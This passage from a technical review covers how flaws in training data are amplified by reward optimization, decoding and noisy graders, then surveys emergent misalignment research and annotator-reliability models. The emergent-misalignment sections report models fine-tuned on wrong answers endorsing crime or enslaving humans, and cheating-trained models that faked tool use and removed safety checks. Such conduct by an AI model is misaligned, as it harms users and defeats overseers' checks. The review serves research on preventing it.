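where π is the share of sampled answers that show the behavior, A is their average advantage over the group, and c is a constant of the training recipe. At the same advantage, a behavior in 30% of answers gets 30 times the push of one in 1%. The company compared its predictions with results from 318 training runs, and found that starting prevalence and advantage together predicted the outcome better than starting prevalence alone. It also found that reinforcement learning could change the prevalence of a behavior dramatically. This qualifies the findings of Bhatia and colleagues and of Engels and colleagues that fine-tuning largely settles a model's values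 and safety behavior.

A behavior that never appears cannot earn a reward, so in theory a developer could stop a fault from spreading by removing every trace of it before reinforcement learning. Clean demonstrations may not achieve this, because the model might have learned the fault in pretraining. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning as amplifying behaviors learned in pretraining. Researchers are still working out how to measure the training pressures that make a trait more common. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a framework for identifying them.

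### When the better answer carries the bias

Preference comparisons usually include the model's own answers. If a model's best answers are also biased, annotators who care only about quality will choose the biased ones, and the reward model may learn to value the bias too. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a model that writes this way in *Alignment Tampering*. The mechanism does not require the model to know anything about its training, though the name suggests a scheming model.

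The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that, when a prompt contained the phrase "can you", it gave either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that did not. They generated four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, had GPT-4.1 rank them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and paired the best answer with the worst. Only the best answer mentioned AI in 41.21% of these pairs, and only the worst did in 0.12%. With human judges, the figures were 36.05% and 1.31%.

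When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time, but the reward model trained on its rankings preferred the one with "AI" in 76.9% of such pairs. Training with either PPO or DPO raised the share of answers that mentioned AI from 19.4% to 100%, while GPT-4.1 also judged the answers to be improving. Best-of-N sampling amplified nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of Coca-Cola and a desire for self-preservation.

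The effect also appeared in a version without the hidden phrase, where 45.4% of answers mentioned AI with ordinary sampling, 65.0% with the better of two answers, and 97.2% with the best of sixteen. If an answer that mentioned AI had always beaten one that didn't, the better of two would have mentioned AI 1 − 0.546² = 70% of the time. The actual 65.0% is close to that, so selecting for quality nearly always favored the answer that mentioned AI when only one of the two did.

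Further experiments varied the link between bias and quality, and separated the model's part in the problem from the reward model's:

- When biased answers were only slightly better, best-of-sixteen sampling raised their share from 11.0% to 33.2%. When they were no better, their share did not rise.
- Four outside reward models, all of which preferred answers without "AI" when other things were equal, still amplified the bias. They were choosing among this model's answers, in which the bias came with quality.
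- The biased reward data also affected ordinary models whose own answers did not link bias and quality. With PPO, the rate rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in Qwen3-4B and from 11.0% to 15.0% in Llama-3.2-3B.
- Replacing just 5% of an ordinary preference dataset with biased pairs was enough to produce amplification under best-of-N sampling.

Existing remedies reduced the bias mainly by limiting the improvement in quality. Two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features held the bias to 59% and 67%, but models trained with them gave better answers than the original model only 64% and 70% of the time. With a third reward model, the bias reached 100% and the win rate exceeded 90%. Collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model eventually slowed the growth of the bias, but also slowed the gains in quality.

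Hahm and colleagues deliberately linked bias to quality, and whether a strong link arises in ordinary training is still an open question. Demonstrations could plausibly create a milder one. If Emma and others who oppose kidney sales are the best writers in the pool, while most supporters answer as carelessly as David, the model may learn to write its clearest answers against kidney sales. Annotators who prefer clear writing will then push it further toward opposition without expressing any view on kidney sales. A developer could check for this before training by comparing the quality of the demonstrations on each side. In Bhatia and colleagues' standard preference data, the two answers usually took nearly the same stance, so choosing the better-written one could do little to favor either side.

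### When the grader makes mistakes

For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with a program that compares an answer with an answer key or runs tests on code. These checks make mistakes too. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyze how such mistakes affect GRPO. They summarize the grader in one number:

J = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted.

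If p is the model's probability of giving a wrong answer, it changes over training time t as

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive when p is between 0 and 1, so J decides the direction. A grader that accepts 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones has a J of 0.3, and wrong answers become rarer. If the grader accepts half of each, J is zero and there is no systematic change. If it accepts 40% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, errors grow until they take over.

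The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python code and added errors to the grading. The model's accuracy on new problems rose when the grader was better than chance (J above zero) and fell when it was worse (J below zero). They conclude that if a grader beats chance, its errors slow learning but do not change the final result.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that wrong answer keys reduce accuracy more than earlier researchers had reported. Those researchers had reported that training on entirely wrong keys worked almost as well as training on correct ones, but at least 16% of their "wrong" answers were correct. When Zhu and Kang removed these correct answers and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the rest with GRPO, accuracy on three groups of mathematics tests was 8.5% to 10.0% lower than with correct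 keys. Even 10% wrong answers reduced accuracy by 1.5%.

Real mistakes also lowered accuracy. Zhu and Kang took 600 training questions from BIRD, the database task that Ye and colleagues also used, and found errors in 372 of them. Five models were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate when trained on the original answers than when trained on the corrected ones.

The two studies differ in the kind of error they consider. Rad and colleagues' theory covers errors like Anna's slip. A grader may reject a right answer once and accept it the next time, so repeated attempts reveal which answer is better. A wrong answer key is more like Ben's misconception, because it leads to the same verdict every time. If 10% of the keys are wrong and the grading is otherwise perfect, J is well above zero on average. But on the questions with wrong keys, the grader never accepts a right answer, and J is negative if the model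 sometimes gives the key's answer.

It also explains why Zhu and Kang found no consistent improvement when they corrected for noise with a version of forward correction adapted to rewards, even though they gave it the true error rate. Four other modified training methods did no better on mathematics when half of the keys were wrong.

The wrong keys did more harm because they came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own failed attempts, so the model was already inclined to give those answers. During training it received 149% more reward on average with the wrong keys than with the right ones, and its answers became less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop. A developer who trains a model on its own unchecked answers runs a similar risk.

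Even so, the model trained on entirely wrong answer keys did not collapse. It performed about as well as, or slightly worse than, one rewarded only for putting its answer in the requested format, probably because a wrong answer to one problem rarely applies to another, while the format applies to all of them. Answer keys made of random numbers did more damage, leaving the model 6.7% to 27.8% less accurate than before training.

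When rewards are unrelated to the answer, J is zero, and Rad and colleagues predict no systematic change. However, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) suggests that random rewards reinforce the answers a model already favors if the prompts cover a narrow subject that it usually gets right.

### Several acceptable answers

Training with a perfect grader can still suppress a minority view. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, if a question has several right answers, the one most common at the start eventually displaces the others. Reflection AI's formula explains why: when two answers have the same advantage, one given 60% of the time gains log-weight 1.5 times as fast as one given 40% of the time, and the gap widens as training continues. If a grader accepted any careful answer to the kidney question, a 60/40 split could therefore become near unanimity,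 and raising the temperature afterward would do little to restore the lost view.

This version of the theory leaves out the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Shapira and colleagues' ideal case includes the penalty. There, two answers with equal rewards have equal weights, so a 60/40 split between them stays the same. A strong enough penalty might therefore preserve minority views, though it would also limit improvements elsewhere.

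*Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can train a model to use different strategies from its pretraining for different problems, rather than one strategy for all of them. A model might learn to use one moral framework for organ sales and another for taxation. That would preserve some variety across questions, but not disagreement about a single question.

### When faults grow, hold or shrink

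The table applies to a fault that competes with one better answer. The decoding row assumes a temperature below 1, and the noisy grading row applies to each question separately.

| Stage | Grows | Holds | Shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | In some real models, for reasons not yet established | In an ideal model with unlimited data | When the fault is harder to learn than the right answer |
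| Decoding | The fault is the likelier answer | The two are equally likely | The fault is the less likely answer |
| Reward optimization | Faulty answers have the higher average weight | The weights are equal, or the fault is absent or universal | Faulty answers have the lower average weight |
| Noisy grading | The grader accepts the fault more often than the right answer | It accepts both equally often | It accepts the fault less often |

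The effects of reward optimization and low-temperature decoding can compound. If a fine-tuned model has a two-way choice between answers with and without a fault, and the fault appears in 30% of its answers, decoding at a temperature of 0.5 lowers this to 16%. If reward optimization first doubles the fault's odds, the rate rises to 46%, and decoding lowers it only to 42%. If reward optimization quadruples the odds, the rate rises to 63%, and because this is above one half, the same decoding setting raises it further, to 75%.

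## How narrow errors spread into general behavior

Reward optimization and decoding can make a fault more common than it was in the data, and fine-tuning on wrong answers can produce faults that the data never contained. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including some in favor of enslaving humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists 41 datasets that have reportedly caused it.

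If training on wrong answers about kidneys could change what a model says about honesty or power, a developer could not contain an error by knowing its topic. But nearly all the evidence that errors spread this way comes from deliberately wrong answers.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the finding to eight other fields, including health, law, mathematics and car maintenance. For each field, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The researchers fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then gave them 44 prompts on other subjects. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. A copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme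 and counterfeiting money when a user asked for quick ways to get money.

Every set of wrong answers caused misalignment, and no set of correct answers did. Subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones. Rewarding wrong answers in reinforcement learning also misaligned o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Because a reward is only a number and gives the model no malicious wording to copy, the researchers suspect that the model already had some representation of the broader behavior.

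Other models vary in how easily they develop the problem. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with over 200 billion parameters. It usually appeared after the model had mastered its task, so stopping training early often prevented it. But size can't be the whole explanation, because *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found it in all four open models tested, which had 7 to 27 billion parameters. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the length of the training answers can also affect the result.

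### How much wrong data it takes

Few real datasets contain only wrong answers. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples on coding, finance, health or law, varying the share of wrong answers in each set. The errors were obvious in some runs and subtle in others, except in coding, where they were always obvious. A model trained mostly on obvious errors advised a student saving for a family to put everything into high-risk stocks. Another, trained mostly on subtle errors, gave the outdated answer that American patents go to whoever invents first.

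A judge model graded each fine-tuned model's answers to new questions in its own field and to unrelated prompts. The table gives the percentage of in-field answers that were poor or dangerous and the percentage of answers to unrelated prompts that were harmful.

| Wrong answers in training | Bad answers, coding | Bad answers, law (obvious errors) | Bad answers, law (subtle errors) | Harmful elsewhere, law (obvious) | Harmful elsewhere, law (subtle) |
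|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 10 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 29 | 41 | 10 | 2.3 | 0 |
| 90% | 49 | 90 | 85 | 29.7 | 46.5 |

Finance followed the same pattern. When 90% of the training data was wrong, 22.5% of answers to unrelated prompts were harmful if the errors were obvious and 38.9% if they were subtle. With 75% wrong data, the figures were 9.5% and 5.0%, and with 50% or less they were zero. The models trained on bad code gave no harmful answers to unrelated prompts, whatever the share of bad code. For health, the paper's table of harmful answers repeats the finance figures exactly, so the real result is unknown.

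The paper contradicts itself about the effect of smaller shares of wrong data. According to its abstract, 10% to 25% wrong data dramatically lowers performance within the field without affecting moral alignment. According to its conclusion, safety is at risk too. But in its results section, the effect of the same share is described as insignificant, and the figures support that reading. With 25% wrong data, 5% of coding answers were bad, compared with 4% before fine-tuning, and at most 1% of answers were bad in the other fields.

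The share of excellent answers fell sharply. In law, it dropped from 78% before fine-tuning to 9% after fine-tuning on data with 10% obvious errors. However, Ouyang and colleagues did not fine-tune a copy of the model on correct answers alone, so fine-tuning itself may have caused this drop.

Wang and colleagues also mixed right and wrong answers in sets of 6,000. They found mild misalignment when 75% of the code was insecure, and when only 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong.

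Part of the difference probably comes from how the two groups sampled answers. Ouyang and colleagues used a temperature of zero, which usually hides a harmful answer that a model would otherwise give one time in five. They also seem to have taken one answer per prompt, since the 2.3% in the table is one in 44. Wang and colleagues sampled the same prompts repeatedly, so they could detect rarer behavior. The fields also differ, since the lowest threshold comes from health, for which Ouyang and colleagues have no usable figures.

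In GPT-4o, an internal feature that Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" became noticeably more active when just 5% of the data was wrong, although the model still gave no misaligned answers in their test. Having 25% to 75% wrong data produced some misaligned answers, and 75% to 90% often made a harmful answer the most likely one.

A model's behavior can change even when the model scores zero on the 44 prompts. Wang and colleagues also trained models to cheat on programming tests. These models scored zero too, but they more often pretended to have used tools they lacked and more often removed safety checks that blocked a goal.

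The percentage of wrong answers is also a crude measure of risk. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and sycophancy. Half of the datasets came from two real training collections, and in some of these datasets flawed examples made up 10%, 25% or 50% of the data. In the portion set aside for testing, a given kind of misbehavior clearly increased in only about 22% of cases. The choice of dataset explained more of the variation than the choice of model or the kind of misbehavior.

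### The persona explanation

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text in the voices of many characters, including swindlers, satirists and fictional villains. Wang and colleagues propose that fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens one or more of these characters. A model trained on bad advice about cars could learn to give bad advice only about cars, or it could become more like someone who gives bad advice about everything. Both changes make the training answers more probable, and the loss has no term for how broadly the model should apply what it learns. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues in which the broad solution was more stable than the narrow one and reached a lower loss.

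Wang and colleagues looked for such characters using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that often correspond to recognizable kinds of text. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most in the misaligned models. They then tested each feature by steering, which means adding its pattern to the model's activity, or subtracting it, while the model writes.

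Ten features stood out. The strongest, the toxic persona, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and several others respond to sarcasm or satire. Adding the toxic persona to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned copies reduced their misalignment. Its activity perfectly separated the aligned models from the misaligned ones in the fields the researchers tested, which suggests it could help screen data. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in the written reasoning of some of the reasoning models.

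Vetter and colleagues repeated the steering tests on their four open models. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice had made 17% to 35% of the models' answers misaligned. The researchers then steered models without this training. In Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, strengthening a single feature made 62% of answers misaligned, with no more than 10% incoherent. The feature normally responds to attempts to talk an assistant into an "evil" mode. Features chosen at random almost never had such an effect, so general disturbance of the model does not explain the result. But only about 20% of the features the researchers had selected as promising caused misalignment.

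These tests show that existing features can produce the behavior, but not what kind of training data activates them. To find out, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated 23 features that had caused misalignment, and found many stories of villains, domination and manipulation. For three of these features, they had a language model clean up each document's formatting and write a suitable prompt for it, then fine-tuned models on these prompt-document pairs. The highest rate of misaligned answers in any run was 4.6%, and 32% of the answers in that run were incoherent.

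The researchers then had GPT-4o mini write new prompts and answers inspired by the same documents. Training on these produced up to 10.8% misaligned answers, with only 5% incoherent. At the same training settings, Gemma 3 gave 10.4% misaligned answers when the inspiration was villainous documents and 4.0% when it was random ones. Both the content and the form of the training data therefore mattered. Form may matter because a web story doesn't look like an assistant's reply, even with a prompt in front of it, and so may not teach the model anything about how an assistant behaves. The effect may instead come from something in the wording of model-written text. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it didn't include human-written answers based on the same material.

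### Distance and collapse

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuned models tended to give more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to the fine-tuning data, whereas a complete change of character should affect all sorts of prompts. They took 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way and measured each one's distance from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73. This correlation looks somewhat stronger than it would have otherwise, because the researchers averaged prompts in groups and reported the best layer of each model. The pattern disappeared when they instead instructed a model to act evil.

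The format of the data affected this closeness. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. These changes reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5% across their tests. Li and colleagues also extracted the internal direction associated with misalignment from a model trained on insecure code, and removed it from a copy trained on bad medical advice. That copy became more misaligned, so the two models can't have shared a single "evil" direction.

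This suggests that the model doesn't switch persona completely. Features for unpleasant characters could still contribute, with prompts that resemble the training data activating them more strongly. If so, training on bad advice about kidney donation would be more likely to affect the model's responses to other requests for advice than its translations.

Costa and Vicente (2026) suggest in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning can also damage a model's ability to keep the characters it plays distinct. They asked models to answer 30 moral questions, on a scale from 0 to 5, as each of 100 characters, such as a Himalayan tour guide. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code, and 48% after fine-tuning on secure code. The models also became less consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly as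 the same character.

Much of this change came from fine-tuning on any code, since secure code also had a substantial effect. Insecure code had an extra effect in all four model families tested, without a detectable loss of general knowledge. In one of them, a Qwen model, the internal representations of 1,000 characters also varied along fewer dimensions near the output.

This kind of collapse can accompany a shift toward a darker character. But most of the insecure models, when they were not playing a role, did not answer moral questions as a villain would. They rated care and fairness highly, along with almost everything else, whereas the original models rated both low when they played toxic characters. The loss of moderate answers may still be a problem for a developer who cares about values, even if no answer is malicious. A model that once discussed kidney sales with qualifications might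 come to support or oppose them outright, although nobody has tested that.

### When clean data strengthens a hidden trait

In the experiments on mixtures, more correct data meant less misbehavior. Training on correct data also helps after a model has become misaligned. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model misaligned by insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training it instead on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the figure to 0.5%.

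Adding clean data can make a narrow error spread further when the flawed examples share a recognizable cue. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) gave two small models 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for a bird and received an outdated name from an 1838 book. Afterward, at most 10% of the models' answers to Michael on other subjects sounded like the 19th century. When the researchers added 20,000 similar examples in which other users received current names, the figure rose above 70% for Michael and stayed low for everyone else.

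The same thing happened with misconduct. Developers sometimes pair examples of cheating with an instruction that asks for it, hoping that the model won't learn to cheat unasked. Clarke and colleagues trained a model only on such examples. When unrelated questions included the instruction, 6.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. They then replaced 80% of the examples with honest answers to similar tasks under an ordinary instruction. Misalignment rose to 15.7% with the cheating instruction, but without it the rate stayed close to the untrained model's. The total number of examples did not change, so extra training does not explain the increase.

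The researchers offer a simple regression model as an explanation. Each flawed example contains both a task, such as naming a bird, and a cue, such as the name Michael. With only flawed examples, either could account for the unusual answer, and training tends to credit the task because it is the more prominent of the two. When Michael later asks about something else, the task is absent and nothing happens. Clean examples contain the task without the unusual answer, so the model learns to credit the cue instead. In a prompt with the cue but not the task, the share of the trait that the model shows is

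L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c)),

where n_p is the number of flawed examples and n_c the number of clean ones. The value q, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the flawed ones. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists crediting the task and the cue, and a is much smaller than c.

With 5,000 flawed examples and the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 3% without clean data. Adding 5,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 63%, and adding 100,000 raises it to 76%. Unrelated clean data, with q = 0, leaves it at 3%. The real results were broadly similar. In the cheating experiment, replacing the honest answers with mathematics problems removed the effect, and replacing them with general instructions weakened it. The regression does not explain why enough flawed examples sometimes taught a trait without any clean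 data.

Mixing harmless data in with flawed examples can make a fault less frequent overall while teaching the model when to show it. Clarke and colleagues describe earlier work in which this mixing stopped misalignment on ordinary prompts, but the problem returned when a prompt resembled the flawed examples. Thresholds measured on ordinary prompts could miss this conditional behavior.

The experiments used small models and examples designed to share a cue. Random slips like Anna's have no common cue, so clean data should dilute them as usual. A batch of answers from one vendor may have one. If the vendor's writers share Ben's misconception and all use the same template, while other vendors answer similar questions correctly without that template, the model might learn to repeat the misconception whenever the template appears. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing such cues before mixing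 data from different sources, but have not tested this as a safeguard.

### What is known about ordinary mistakes

Emergent misalignment may depend on the kind of person the wrong answers imply. Someone who tells patients never to see a doctor seems reckless or malicious, while someone who has misunderstood the risks of kidney donation seems mistaken. If the persona explanation is right, training on these two kinds of answers might teach a model different things.

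The most direct evidence is in an appendix to Wang and colleagues' paper. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written code with real security flaws, on mathematics answers that people had got wrong, and on general questions and answers with other defects, such as references to a missing graph. Once they excluded models that had become noticeably incoherent, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned. The flawed datasets produced only slightly more misalignment than good ones, and not consistently. The toxic persona feature stayed mostly inactive.

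This is encouraging, especially since deliberately wrong mathematics answers from GPT-4o had caused broad misalignment. But the models became incoherent after only 5 to 10 steps of training on human text, whether the data was good or bad. The models that were still coherent may have seen too few mistakes to learn much from them. When GPT-4o lightly reworded the human answers, the models stayed more coherent and were less misaligned, which suggests that unfamiliar phrasing caused much of the trouble. Wang and colleagues do not rule out emergent misalignment from human data.

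They also found that harmless human data can worsen existing misalignment. A version of GPT-4o without safety training gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, mostly in a few narrow areas. Fine-tuning it on human-written or reward-hacking datasets as much as tripled that rate, largely in the same areas.

Vetter and colleagues knew of no case in which fine-tuning on human-written data had caused emergent misalignment. Their own test used web documents about villains rather than annotators' mistakes, so it is weak evidence about someone like Ben. A further hint comes from Chen and colleagues, whose best predictor of misbehavior was a language model's score of how coherently a dataset pushed toward a trait, as opposed to containing scattered noise. A dataset's highest score had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of kinds of misbehavior that rose after training. A shared misconception is more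 coherent than a collection of slips, but it need not suggest bad intent.

Data without errors can cause similar problems, so correcting every mistake would not remove the risk. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmless aesthetic preferences, and 5.9% of the models' coherent answers to unrelated questions were misaligned.

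Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained four models on appropriate answers about matters such as livestock breeding, where choosing animals by sex is normal. The share of misaligned answers about equality between men and women rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29–51%. On the standard test for emergent misalignment, the same models scored no higher than 1.8%. In a parallel experiment on privacy, general safety examples did not reliably prevent the problem, even when they outnumbered the training examples four to one.

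Perhaps the largest gap in the evidence concerns mistakes that a language model makes while trying to answer well. These mistakes are not deliberate, but they are written in the style that has most often caused emergent misalignment, and models now write many demonstrations. Ye and colleagues trained student models on this kind of answer but tested them only on the kinds of task used in training.

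## Models that infer a true answer and each annotator's reliability

Latent-truth models can help a developer find mistakes in the data before training. They assume that each item has one hidden correct answer, and they estimate it together with each annotator's reliability from the record of who answered what. Loss correction can undo random errors only if the developer knows the error rate, but latent-truth models need neither that rate nor an answer key. They can also give more weight to more reliable annotators, whereas a majority vote counts a transplant surgeon and a hurried crowdworker equally.

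We could tell which annotators are reliable if we knew the correct answers, but finding those answers is easier when we already know who is reliable. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that starts from a rough guess and uses the estimates of the answers and of annotator reliability to improve each other.

### The Dawid-Skene model

The model has three parts:

- Tᵢ is the hidden correct answer to item i.
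- π(t) is the share of items whose correct answer is t.
- Cⱼ(t, k) is the probability that annotator j answers k when the correct answer is t.

The values of C for one annotator form a table called a confusion matrix. Someone who says "yes" too readily might have this one:

| Correct answer | Says yes | Says no |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| No | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The model also assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. Two people may both find "no" questions difficult, but in the model, one person's mistake on a particular "no" question doesn't make the other person any more or less likely to get it wrong.

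Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply the model to preference data and set out its two alternating steps. One step uses the current confusion matrices to estimate the probability that t is the correct answer to item i:

γᵢ(t) = π(t) · Πⱼ Cⱼ(t, yᵢⱼ) / Σₛ π(s) · Πⱼ Cⱼ(s, yᵢⱼ),

where yᵢⱼ is annotator j's answer. The other step uses these probabilities to update each confusion matrix:

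Cⱼ(t, k) = Σᵢ γᵢ(t) · [yᵢⱼ = k] / Σᵢ γᵢ(t).

The sums run over the items that annotator j answered, and the bracket is 1 if the annotator answered k and 0 otherwise. The share π(t) becomes the average of γᵢ(t) over all items. Repeating the two steps never makes the recorded answers less probable under the model, but it can converge to a solution that is not the best one. The result therefore depends on the starting point, which is commonly a majority vote.

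Suppose three annotators answer a yes-or-no factual question, and the two answers are equally likely in advance. One annotator, who is right 90% of the time, says "yes". The other two are each right 60% of the time, and both say "no". A majority vote gives "no". Under the model, these three answers have a probability of 0.9 · 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.144 if the correct answer is "yes", and 0.1 · 0.6 · 0.6 = 0.036 if it is "no". The probability that the correct answer is "yes" is therefore 0.144/(0.144 + 0.036), or 80%.

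The more accurate annotator's "yes" multiplies the odds of "yes" by 9, and each less accurate annotator's "no" divides them by 1.5. Six of the less accurate annotators would all have to answer "no" to outweigh the more accurate one. When the method next updates the confusion matrices, it treats this item as 80% of a "yes" item and 20% of a "no" item, so it credits the more accurate annotator with 0.8 of a right answer and each of the others with 0.2.

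Dawid and Skene's model ignores the difficulty of individual items, so a wrong answer to a hard item counts as much against an annotator as a wrong answer to an easy one. In 2009, Whitehill and colleagues added difficulty in a model called GLAD. In GLAD, annotator j answers item i correctly with probability σ(aⱼ · eᵢ), where aⱼ is the annotator's ability and eᵢ is the item's easiness. An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, but only 55% of the time when the easiness is 0.1, so a wrong answer to the harder item barely lowers the estimate of the annotator's ability. GLAD still assumes that every item has a correct answer, so if informed people split evenly over kidney sales, it would treat the question as very difficult.

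### Learning from demonstrators of unequal skill

Votes are easy to compare when several people answer the same question. Robot operators and chess players rarely face exactly the same situation twice, so their demonstrations offer no votes to count. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, solve this by comparing each demonstrator with the model that is learning from all of them. In their method, ILEED, the probability that demonstrator i takes action a in situation s is

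fᵢ(a | s) = ρᵢ(s) · p(a | s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s)) / A,

where p is the behavior the model is learning, A is the number of possible actions, and ρᵢ(s) is the demonstrator's skill, from 0 to 1. A demonstrator with a skill of 1 acts exactly as the ideal model would, and one with a skill of 0 acts at random. Skill can vary with the situation:

ρᵢ(s) = σ(v(s) · ωᵢ),

where v(s) is a list of numbers describing the abilities that the situation calls for, and ωᵢ describes how much of each ability the demonstrator has. Training adjusts the behavior and the skills together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible.

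ILEED beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, including simple computer games and controlling a robot arm. Its average improvement was 7%. In one test, three simulated demonstrators each specialized in one of three tasks: unlocking a door, crossing a strip of lava and reaching a green square. Outside their specialties, they acted competently only 10% of the time. The best of them scored 0.58 out of 1 on average, while the model that learned from all three scored 0.80. When all three were fully competent at every task, the model scored 0.89 and the best demonstrator 0.94, so estimating skill can slightly reduce performance when all the demonstrators are competent.

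The method also ranked five groups of human chess players in the same order as their official ratings, using only their endgame moves and not the rules of chess, though its skill estimates ranged only from 0.921 to 0.933.

Demonstrators' skill can't always be separated from the ideal behavior. Suppose that 70% of demonstrators' answers support kidney sales. The public may be divided, so that the ideal model supports sales 70% of the time and every demonstrator is fully skilled. Or the public may be unanimous but careless, so that the ideal model always supports sales and demonstrators have a skill of 0.4, meaning they follow the ideal model 40% of the time and otherwise pick one of two answers at random (0.4 + 0.6/2 = 0.7). Beliaev and colleagues prove that the ambiguity disappears under certain conditions, one of which is that the abilities each situation calls for are known in advance.

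ILEED also treats every mistake as random, so it expects slips like Anna's rather than misconceptions like Ben's. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, assume instead that all demonstrators mix the same two ways of acting, a good one and a worse one, in different proportions. Their method has two stages:

1. A classifier learns to guess which demonstrator produced each action. Better demonstrators produce more of the good actions, so these guesses carry information about quality. The method converts them into a probability that each action is good, estimates each demonstrator's skill as the share of their actions that are probably good, and repeats.
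2. The learning model practices in the environment, which gives the method new behavior to compare with the demonstrations and a chance to correct its scores.

The researchers tested this on four simulated robots with six synthetic demonstrators each. When the share of good actions ranged from 10% to 90% across demonstrators, the first stage classified more than 99.9% of the actions correctly. The final models earned at least twice the reward of any competing method that was not given information about which demonstrations were good. On the four-legged robot, their average reward was 6,085, compared with 1,428 for ILEED, which wrongly assumed that mistakes were random.

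The classifier has much less information for telling good actions from bad when demonstrators have similar shares of good actions. When those shares ranged only from 5% to 15%, just 43% to 79% of the actions that the first stage marked as good were actually good. The second stage raised this to between 88% and 99.9%, but it relied on practice in a simulator, which isn't available for moral questions.

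The demonstrations don't show which of the two ways of acting is good, so the method sometimes gets them backward. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the same ambiguity for an observer who can't rule out that someone's values and mistakes are both reversed. Pan and colleagues fix the method by asking an expert to check a few actions, and find that checking one is usually enough. An expert can easily tell whether a robot is walking or falling over, but on a question like kidney sales, the same check would amount to asking the expert which side is right.

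### REALM and language models

*REALM* adapts ILEED's formula to fine-tuning a language model on questions with a fixed list of K answers. It gives each annotator one skill value, β, and assumes that annotator i answers y with probability

P(y | x, i) = βᵢ · p(y | x) + (1 − βᵢ)/K,

where p is the language model's own probability. The loss is minus the logarithm of this quantity, averaged over all the recorded labels. If every β is 1, it becomes the ordinary fine-tuning loss.

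The formula reduces the influence of an unskilled annotator automatically. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it multiplies the push from each label by

w = βp / (βp + (1 − β)/K),

which is the probability, under the formula, that the label reflects the right answer rather than a guess. With four possible answers, the weights are as follows:

| Annotator's skill | The model gives the label a probability of 0.5 | The model gives it 0.05 |
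|---|---|---|
| β = 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

As the right-hand column shows, even a skilled annotator's label loses a third of its weight when the model gives it a low probability. This is useful if the label is a mistake, but a drawback if it reflects a surgeon's expertise that the model lacks.

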